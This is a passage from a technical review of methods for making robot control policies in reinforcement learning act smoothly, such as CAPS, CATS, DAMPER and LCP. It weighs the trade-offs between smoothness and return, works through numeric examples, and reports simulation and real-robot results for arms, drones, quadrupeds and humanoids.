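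They suggest this happens because a temporal loss restricts the policy's response only along the direction in which the state moves, while a spatial loss restricts it in every direction. Suppose a walking policy multiplies the leg's position by 1 and the body's lean by 5, then adds the two, and both losses square the change in that sum. From one step to the next, the leg position typically changes by 0.1 and the lean by 0.01. If those changes are unrelated, the leg contributes 0.01 to the average temporal loss and the lean contributes 0.0025. If a spatial loss adds noise of size 0.1 to both readings, the leg contributes 0.01 and the lean contributes 0.25.

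The response to leaning, which keeps the robot upright, therefore accounts for 96 per cent of the spatial loss but only 20 per cent of the temporal loss. Strong spatial smoothing would weaken this response, which the robot needs when somebody pushes it.

This seems to leave the policy exposed to sensor noise, which can disturb the lean reading as easily as any other. Researchers had added spatial losses for that reason. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal loss also has a spatial effect. Let D be the average squared difference between the actions in two states drawn independently from those that lead to the same next state. Then

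D ≤ 2 × temporal loss

Suppose two equally likely states lead to the same next state, where the action is 0.5. If the actions in those two states are 0.6 and 0.4, the temporal loss is 0.01. Two independent draws pick different states half the time. The squared difference between the actions is then 0.04, so D is 0.02, which is the limit. Moving both actions closer to 0.5 also moves them closer to each other.

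The proof applies to states that share a next state, not to nearby states in general. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often lead to overlapping sets of next states, and they tested the consequences experimentally. Among hopper states with very similar next states, the average squared difference in action was 0.384 with ordinary PPO and 0.006 with CATS. CATS was about as sensitive to noise as several methods with explicit spatial losses, except on the lander with SAC.

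Adding noise to the next state in the temporal loss lowered sensitivity further on the lander and the pendulum, but it also lowered the return. Spatial smoothing therefore reduced the return when it came from a temporal loss, too.

### Raising the penalty during training

Gradual schedules were already used to train legged robots, which can learn to stand still if the full effort penalty applies from the start. Ahn and colleagues tested whether a schedule helps with smoothness by comparing CATS with two constant penalties. One used the final weight of CATS throughout, and the other used half that weight, the average over the rising schedule.

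| Temporal penalty | Ant, SAC: return | Smoothness score | Walker, SAC: return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 ± 675 | 2.29 | 4,189 ± 676 | 1.27 |
| Half strength | 3,129 ± 556 | 0.53 | 4,465 ± 265 | 0.43 |
| Full strength | 2,572 ± 479 | 0.29 | 4,362 ± 649 | 0.40 |
| Rising from zero to full | 4,251 ± 471 | 0.56 | 4,714 ± 314 | 0.42 |

The result is clearest for the ant, where the half-strength penalty and the rising one produced almost equally smooth policies, but the rising one earned over 1,100 more in return, and the intervals don't overlap. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a rising penalty lets the policy first learn how to earn reward and then smooth what it has learned, whereas a constant penalty restricts the search from the beginning.

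The rising schedule had the highest average return in five of six combinations of robot and algorithm, but the intervals overlap except for the ant trained with SAC. That ant moved less smoothly under the schedule than under the full constant penalty. Nobody has shown that a schedule could lower its smoothness score to 0.29 without reducing return.

### A humanoid that copies people

Return in these tasks mixes speed, effort and staying upright. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to task success in *Athena-WBC*, where they trained policies to make an 80-kilogram humanoid imitate recorded human movements in simulation. They counted an attempt as failed if, at any moment, the robot's height was off by more than 20 centimetres, its heading by more than 0.5 radians, or any tracked body part by more than half a metre.

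The usual reward for this task penalizes effort, such as torque and joint acceleration, and rapid changes in command. Jiang and colleagues removed both kinds of penalty but kept those for exceeding joint limits or letting the feet slip. They then tried replacing the reward penalties with a smoothness term in the policy loss. The first test set contains ten hours of varied movement. The second, harder set contains 227 clips of movements such as turning, squatting and picking up objects.

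| Smoothness pressure | Success, varied set | Success, harder set | Action rate | Action jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 2.01 |
| CAPS, temporal loss only | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAPS loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Removing the reward penalties eliminated about 70 per cent of the failures on the varied set and 43 per cent on the harder one. But the commands became much rougher, with a larger share of their energy at high frequencies in 4,309 of 4,319 clips. Jiang and colleagues consider the policy trained without them unfit for a real robot.

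Grad-CAPS brought the action rate back to within 4 per cent of the reward-penalty version. It kept 60 per cent of the gain in success on the varied set and 45 per cent on the harder one. Its share of high-frequency energy was lower than the reward-penalty policy's in 3,441 clips. CAPS kept slightly less of the gain in success, and its share of high-frequency energy was lower than the reward-penalty policy's in only 584 clips. A different weight might have changed their ranking.

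The team removed the effort penalties along with the smoothness penalties and never put them back, so the Grad-CAPS policy may succeed more often than the one trained with reward penalties because it can use more torque. The results therefore don't show that a loss on the policy is better than a penalty in the reward. Comparing Grad-CAPS with no smoothing isolates the effect of smoothing better, since neither policy has effort penalties. In that comparison, smoothing raised the failure rate from 0.54 to 1.05 per cent on the varied set and from 4.67 to 6.61 per cent on the harder one.

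The penalties also did more harm on fast movements. Removing them cut failures by 65 per cent on fast training clips, such as running and jumping, and by 32 per cent on slow poses that test balance. That fits the idea that quick movements need quick changes in command.

Increasing the weight on the CAPS or Grad-CAPS loss didn't stop some policies from swaying slowly. A slow sway changes the command very little from one step to the next, so these losses hardly penalise it.

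### Giving return priority

If smoothing interferes with learning the task, an algorithm could try to remove only the interference. Training adjusts a network along a gradient, the direction in its parameters that reduces a loss fastest. Ko and colleagues compute one gradient for return, g_R, and one for temporal smoothness, g_T. When the two conflict, meaning that g_R·g_T is negative, their method, DAMPER, removes the part of g_T that opposes g_R:

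g̃_T = g_T − (g_R·g_T / ‖g_R‖²) g_R

Suppose the return gradient g_R is (1, 0) and the smoothness gradient g_T is (−0.5, 0.5). The first component of g_T would undo progress on return, so DAMPER removes it, leaving (0, 0.5). At its strongest setting, DAMPER also scales the smoothness gradient according to the length of g_R, and the combined step becomes (1, 0.71). Without the removal, the same scaling would give (0.29, 0.71), which makes less than a third as much progress on return.

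On the hopper, the removal made a large difference. Ko and colleagues trained policies with TD3, another algorithm that uses a critic. With DAMPER, the return was 3,078 and the smoothness score 0.240. When they simply added the scaled smoothness gradient, the score improved to 0.053 but the return fell to 317, so ranking by smoothness alone would have strongly favored the version with the much lower return.

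DAMPER produced smoother policies than ordinary training in all 12 combinations of six tasks and two algorithms, but the average return fell in seven, including the walker with both algorithms. DAMPER's guarantee covers the critic's estimate over a single small step. Many such steps can lead to a policy with a lower return, particularly because the critic changes as the policy does.

The same study casts doubt on the need for elaborate losses. Ko and colleagues tried 20 constant weights for the temporal loss alone. On the ant with TD3, a weight of 0.75 gave a higher return and smoother actions than CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 or PAVE. They chose that weight after seeing the results of five training runs at each setting, so the margin is probably overstated. Even so, a new method needs to beat a well-tuned temporal loss to show that its extra terms are useful.

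### Repairing L2C2

A method may also appear to preserve return because it barely smooths anything. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found this was true of the original L2C2, which Kobayashi introduced in 2022, and traced the weak smoothing to three faults.

L2C2 was supposed to give more weight to artificial states close to the real one. It drew a random fraction for each number in the state and measured closeness by the largest fraction. With the half-cheetah's 17 numbers, the largest fraction averages 17/18, or 0.94, so nearly every artificial state counts as far away. If the weight can range from 0.01 to 1, it almost always stays close to 0.01. The measure of difference between actions also had an upper limit, so the loss stopped bringing two actions closer together when they were very different. Averaging over all the data also hid a few rough states among many smooth ones.

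The redesigned version rescales the distances, uses a measure without an upper limit, and gives more weight to the worst cases. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested it with two algorithms on a double pendulum, a hopper and a 15-segment swimmer, with 20 training runs per combination. The policies became smoother in all six combinations, and performance improved in all except the hopper with one of the algorithms. In several cases the actions became larger as well as smoother, so the smoothing didn't work merely by shrinking the actions.

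On the ant, by contrast, the return fell as they strengthened the smoothing. They attribute this to the task, which rewards the ant for running as fast as it can.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

If the best possible policy is rough, any limit on roughness excludes it and so lowers the highest reward a controller can reach. The earlier task of moving a 1-kilogram mass 1 metre as fast as possible shows how large the loss can be. If the controller changes steadily from full thrust to full braking over r seconds, the move takes √(4 + r²/3) seconds. The last column gives the sum of the squared changes in force during the reversal, at 100 samples per second.

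| Duration of the reversal (s) | Duration of the move (s) | Squared changes in force (N²) |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 2.000 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.001 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.021 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 2.082 | 0.04 |
| The whole move | 2.449 | 0.016 |

Smoothing always increases the duration here, but the first 98 per cent of the reduction adds only 1 per cent. The last small improvement, from 0.04 to 0.016, adds 18 per cent. A trade-off can therefore be inherent in the task yet too small to notice until the smoothing becomes strong.

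The pendulum and the lander fit that pattern. With SAC, CATS reduced the pendulum's smoothness score from 0.98 to 0.29 while the return stayed at −149, with intervals narrower than ±2 points. The lander's score fell by more than half while its return stayed at about 277. Both tasks mostly reward reaching a calm state and staying there, so rapid commands had added almost nothing to the return.

The evidence that smoothness inherently reduces reward is stronger for fast movement. The humanoid succeeded somewhat less often even when trained with a smoothness loss instead of reward penalties, and constant penalties reduced the ant's return in the studies by Kobayashi and Yamanaka and by Ahn and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues preserved the ant's return by increasing the penalty during training, so at least part of the loss came from the penalty's timing. That result doesn't rule out a trade-off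 for ants that earn higher returns. Every average ant return above 5,000 reported by Ko and colleagues came with a smoothness score above 1.2, while CATS had a return of 4,251 and a score of 0.56. Differences in software and training may explain some of that gap.

The apparent loss of reward also depends on how good the ordinary policy was. CATS with SAC produced hoppers with a return of 3,046 and a smoothness score of 0.26, and DAMPER with TD3 produced almost the same result, 3,078 and 0.24. Smoothing appears as a gain in the first study because the ordinary policy returned only 2,656, and as a loss in the second because it returned 3,604.

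A fairer test would start with the strongest ordinary policy available for the task, then smooth it in small steps and record the best return at each level of smoothness. When training uses a constant smoothness loss from the start, any drop in return combines the effect of being smooth with the effect of learning under a restriction.

### Why some smoothing raises return

A limit on roughness can't improve the best possible policy, but training rarely finds that policy, and smoothing can help by making training more reliable. The five landers that Ko and colleagues trained with ordinary SAC had an average reward of 163, with a standard deviation of 140. With DAMPER, the average was 282 and the standard deviation was 24. Ahn and colleagues used well-tuned settings, and their ordinary SAC landers already averaged 276. Smoothing added only 2 points. Much of the benefit in the first study may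 therefore have come from preventing bad training runs, which better settings could also have done.

Smoothing may also correct for errors in the critic. If four neighbouring states have the same best action and the critic's errors in them are independent, an actor that follows the critic exactly will repeat every error, while one that has to give all four nearly the same action will average the errors, which halves their typical size. With stronger smoothing, the average would include states that need different actions, and the return would fall again.

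In some tasks the gain could come from the reward formula. The ant's reward subtracts 0.5 times its summed squared torque at every step, so a policy that stops shaking its legs can earn more without running faster. CATS raised the ant's return with PPO by 1,562, or about 1.6 per step if every episode ran its full length. Reducing the average squared torque by 0.4 at each of the eight joints would produce that whole gain at the same speed. The ordinary policy's return of 1,411 was not far above the roughly 1,000 that a motionless ant could collect. Reporting forward speed and the torque penalty separately would show whether the smoother ant ran faster or only used less torque.

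## Whether smooth policies work better on real robots

Simulators leave out much of what makes rough commands harmful. Real motors respond late and heat up, sensors are noisy, and gears and links flex. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that many simulators assume infinite actuator bandwidth, meaning that a motor follows any command perfectly, however fast the command changes. A policy that sends jittery commands can therefore earn a perfect score in simulation and fail on the robot. This is the best reason to want smoothness even if it reduces simulated return somewhat.

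### From a false reading to a shaking joint

Suppose a policy controls one joint 50 times a second. At each step it reads how far the joint is from its target and commands a movement of −k times that reading. In a simulator where commands take effect immediately, k = 1 is ideal because it removes the whole error in one step, while k = 0.5 removes only half.

Suppose each command on the real robot takes effect one step, or 20 milliseconds, late. The joint is exactly on target when the sensor gives a single false reading of 1 degree. With k = 1, the policy commands a movement of −1 degree. The joint reaches −1 after two steps and stays there for another step, so the sensor reads −1 degree twice and the policy commands a correction of +1 twice. The first correction returns the joint to its target and the second pushes it past. The table shows the joint's position in degrees.

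| Steps after the false reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| k = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

After a single sensor error, the joint keeps swinging about eight times a second with k = 1, but the swing dies out with k = 0.5. The policy with k = 1 would still have scored better in the simulator.

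Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured how much smoother a policy can be in its training simulator than on a real robot. They tested a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that had done well in training but much worse on the robot. They scored torque smoothness on a scale where 1 is the smoothest. Walking forwards on flat ground, the policy scored 0.83 in the simulator and 0.77 on the robot. On stairs, it scored 0.75 in the simulator and 0.59 on the robot. The exception was sideways walking, where torques were slightly smoother on the robot.

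Four policies were also compared on the real robot by pulling it sideways. They kept it upright in 18, 11, 8 and 7 of 20 trials each, the same order as their torque smoothness in simulation. But all seven other measures, including speed error and power, also give this order, so the trials can't show that smoothness kept the robot upright.

### Reaching and placing with a Franka arm

Ahn and colleagues compared three ways of training a Franka Research 3 robot arm: ordinary PPO, PPO with the smoothness losses of CAPS, and PPO with those of CATS. In one task, the arm had to reach a target and keep its hand near it for one second. In the other, the arm started with a cube in its gripper and had to place the cube within 5 centimetres of a target.

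| | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reach, within 10 cm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated reach, smoothness score | 4.35 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Real reach, within 10 cm (36 targets) | 8.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| Real reach, within 5 cm (36 targets) | 2.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Real reach, smoothness score | 6.10 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Real cube placement (10 targets) | 40% | 60% | 50% |

PPO's smoothness score in simulation, about 40 times that of the other two policies, was a sign that it would fail on the robot, while its 10-centimetre success rate was not. On the robot, Ahn and colleagues saw the PPO policy swing too much to keep the hand near the target. The cube task suffered less because the arm only had to reach the target and release the cube.

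The difference between PPO and the two smoothed policies on the reaching task is much too large to be explained by a lucky choice of targets. The difference between CAPS, with 18 successes, and CATS, with 26, is less certain, since it would occur roughly one time in ten if the two policies were equally good. Extra smoothness did not help between these two. CAPS was smoother when reaching but succeeded less often. CATS was very slightly smoother when placing cubes and had one fewer success, though ten placements are too few to rank any of the methods.

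Smooth motion did not make the real arm accurate. Even the best policy stayed within 5 centimetres for only 6 of the 36 targets, compared with a 100 per cent success rate in simulation.

The team deployed only one policy per method, the one with the highest 5-centimetre success rate in simulation, so another training run could have produced a different ranking. They also trained without smoothness penalties in the reward or domain randomisation, the common practice of varying the simulator's physics during training. The PPO policy was therefore easier to beat than one a robotics company would deploy. To run the PPO policy safely, the team had to scale down the movements and make the arm yield like a damped spring, and they applied the same settings to all three policies.

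### Drone flights in 2020

The earlier flights by Mysore and colleagues are often cited for the claim that CAPS cut a drone's power consumption by almost 80 per cent. The team measured current, and compared CAPS with the best policy from Neuroflight, an older training system from the same university. Only one of dozens of Neuroflight policies had been controllable in real flight.

In *How to Train Your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) used the same drone but redesigned the training, and called the result RE+AL. They gave the policy more information, including its own last action, and trained it on commands that resembled a pilot's. They also multiplied the rewards for accuracy, smoothness and suitable thrust together, so a high score on one could not make up for a low score on another.

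The table includes a PID controller, the standard kind that engineers tune by hand. The smoothness scores are in thousandths.

| Controller | Error in flight (degrees/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score, simulation | Smoothness score, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Temporal loss only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial loss only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
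| CAPS (both losses) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 | Not given | Not given |

Neuroflight drew an unusually high current, but even compared with the PID controller, CAPS drew 40 per cent less current, a large saving for a battery-powered drone. Training with CAPS was also more repeatable, since every policy it produced could fly. But these policies were also trained with a simpler reward than Neuroflight's, so the saving can't be credited to smoothing alone.

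The flights also suggest that smoothing can make a real machine respond less well. CAPS had nearly twice the error of the PID controller, and using the spatial loss alone gave an even larger error.

RE+AL had the lowest error and used only 1 amp more than CAPS, so a drone can fly both efficiently and accurately. Its reward included a smoothness term, but the team changed so much else that the flights don't show how much this term contributed.

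### Smoothness or low sensitivity?

The joint example suggests that low sensitivity to readings matters more than smooth commands as such, since k is the policy's sensitivity. The drone results partly support this. Policies trained with the temporal loss alone were smoother than the PID controller in simulation but rougher in flight, and their flight score was about 20 times their simulation score. Adding the spatial loss, which directly lowers sensitivity, reduced the flight score from 1.10 to 0.16.

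The Franka results suggest the opposite, because CATS has no spatial loss and did at least as well as CAPS at reaching. Ahn and colleagues found that CATS also lowers sensitivity, but they measured this on simulated tasks, not on the policies for the Franka arm.

The control rate could explain part of the disagreement. The drone's network computed about 730 commands a second in the RE+AL flights. At that rate the state hardly changes between steps, so a temporal loss penalises even a sensitive policy very little. Sensor noise doesn't shrink in the same way at higher rates. Mysore and colleagues found that networks were more likely to learn rough behaviour when they acted much faster than the machine could respond.

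### Limiting sensitivity on humanoids

In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a method for humanoid robots called Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP, which penalises sensitivity directly. According to *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid controller that uses it, the penalty is the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖²

where π(a | s) is the probability density of action a in state s, and the gradient shows how quickly that density changes with the state. During training, such policies usually add random variation to an average action so that they can explore. If this variation has the same standard deviation σ in every state and for every motor, the penalty works out as ‖J‖²_F / σ², where J is the Jacobian of the average action.

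Doubling σ would therefore cut the penalty to a quarter without making the average action any less sensitive. After training, the robot normally uses only the average action, so the lower penalty would not help on hardware. *PPF* (2025), which aims to suppress motor vibration, avoids this problem by penalising ‖J‖² itself. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* limits sensitivity by constraining the network's weights instead of adding a penalty.

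*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work typically applied the same limit in every direction. This treats readings the robot needs to stay upright the same as any others. Spatial losses share this weakness.

Legs and arms may need different limits too. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree G1 with an acceleration limit of 20 radians per second squared for the arm joints and 600 for the legs and waist. The legs have to react to uneven ground, while the arms should stay steady to carry things. As a joint approaches or exceeds its limit, the simulated episode becomes more likely to end, which forfeits later reward.

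The study compared this method, DeCap, on the robot with a policy trained with ordinary smoothness penalties in the reward. Over three runs, DeCap reduced the arms' average action rate from 0.25 to 0.10 but left the legs' almost unchanged. The wrist shook 18 to 33 per cent less on five kinds of ground. With a 1.2-kilogram weight in one hand, the robot completed every DeCap run unaided, but an operator had to intervene when it used the comparison policy. This result comes closest to showing that smoother arm motion improves task success, but the study does not report the number of interventions.

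Panchal and colleagues tested LCP only in simulation. It lowered the legs' action rate from 12.0 to 8.8, while the ordinary smoothness penalties lowered it to 5.9. LCP had the same average speed error as the roughest policy, 0.28 metres per second, but a lower return for following speed commands, at 30.7 compared with 39.0. More frequent falls could explain the lower return.

They also varied the strength of DeCap's smoothing in simulation. A steeper penalty near the limits reduced violations to a few hundredths of a per cent of steps but raised the speed error from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second. No test has shown whether the real robot would lose as much accuracy.

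### Filters and better simulators

An engineer could also leave the policy unchanged and smooth its commands with a low-pass filter. In the joint example, suppose the filter sends the motor the average of its own last output and the policy's new command. With k = 1, the swing becomes slower and shrinks to about three quarters of a degree, but it never stops. Heavier averaging doesn't stop it either, because the filter delays the commands as it smooths them. With k = 0.5, where the joint already settled without the filter, adding it more than doubles the settling time.

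Mysore and colleagues saw similar problems when they added filters to a trained network on their simple tracking task. Two kinds of filter caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with a filter also failed unless the policy was given its recent history, because the filter makes the effect of each command depend on earlier ones. With that history, training worked on simple tasks but not on the drone. These tests were preliminary and don't rule out a light filter included in the design from the start.

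Adding delay and sensor noise to the simulator addresses the cause more directly. If the simulated joint had the 20-millisecond delay and a noisy sensor, a policy with k = 1 would shake during training and lose reward, so training would favour a lower k even without a smoothness penalty. Wu and colleagues vary the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds in their simulator, along with friction, mass and motor strength. But they also penalise rapid changes in action, and they don't test either method alone. Panchal and colleagues also use domain randomisation, but their policies still differ in how much they shake the robot.

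More accurate models may not be enough either. Neuroflight used a custom simulator that modeled its drone's shape, weight, thrust and motors, but its policies still oscillated in flight. RE+AL used the same simulator and stopped training after about a million steps. In preliminary tests, longer training had made the motor commands noisier on the real drone, even as performance in the simulator kept improving.
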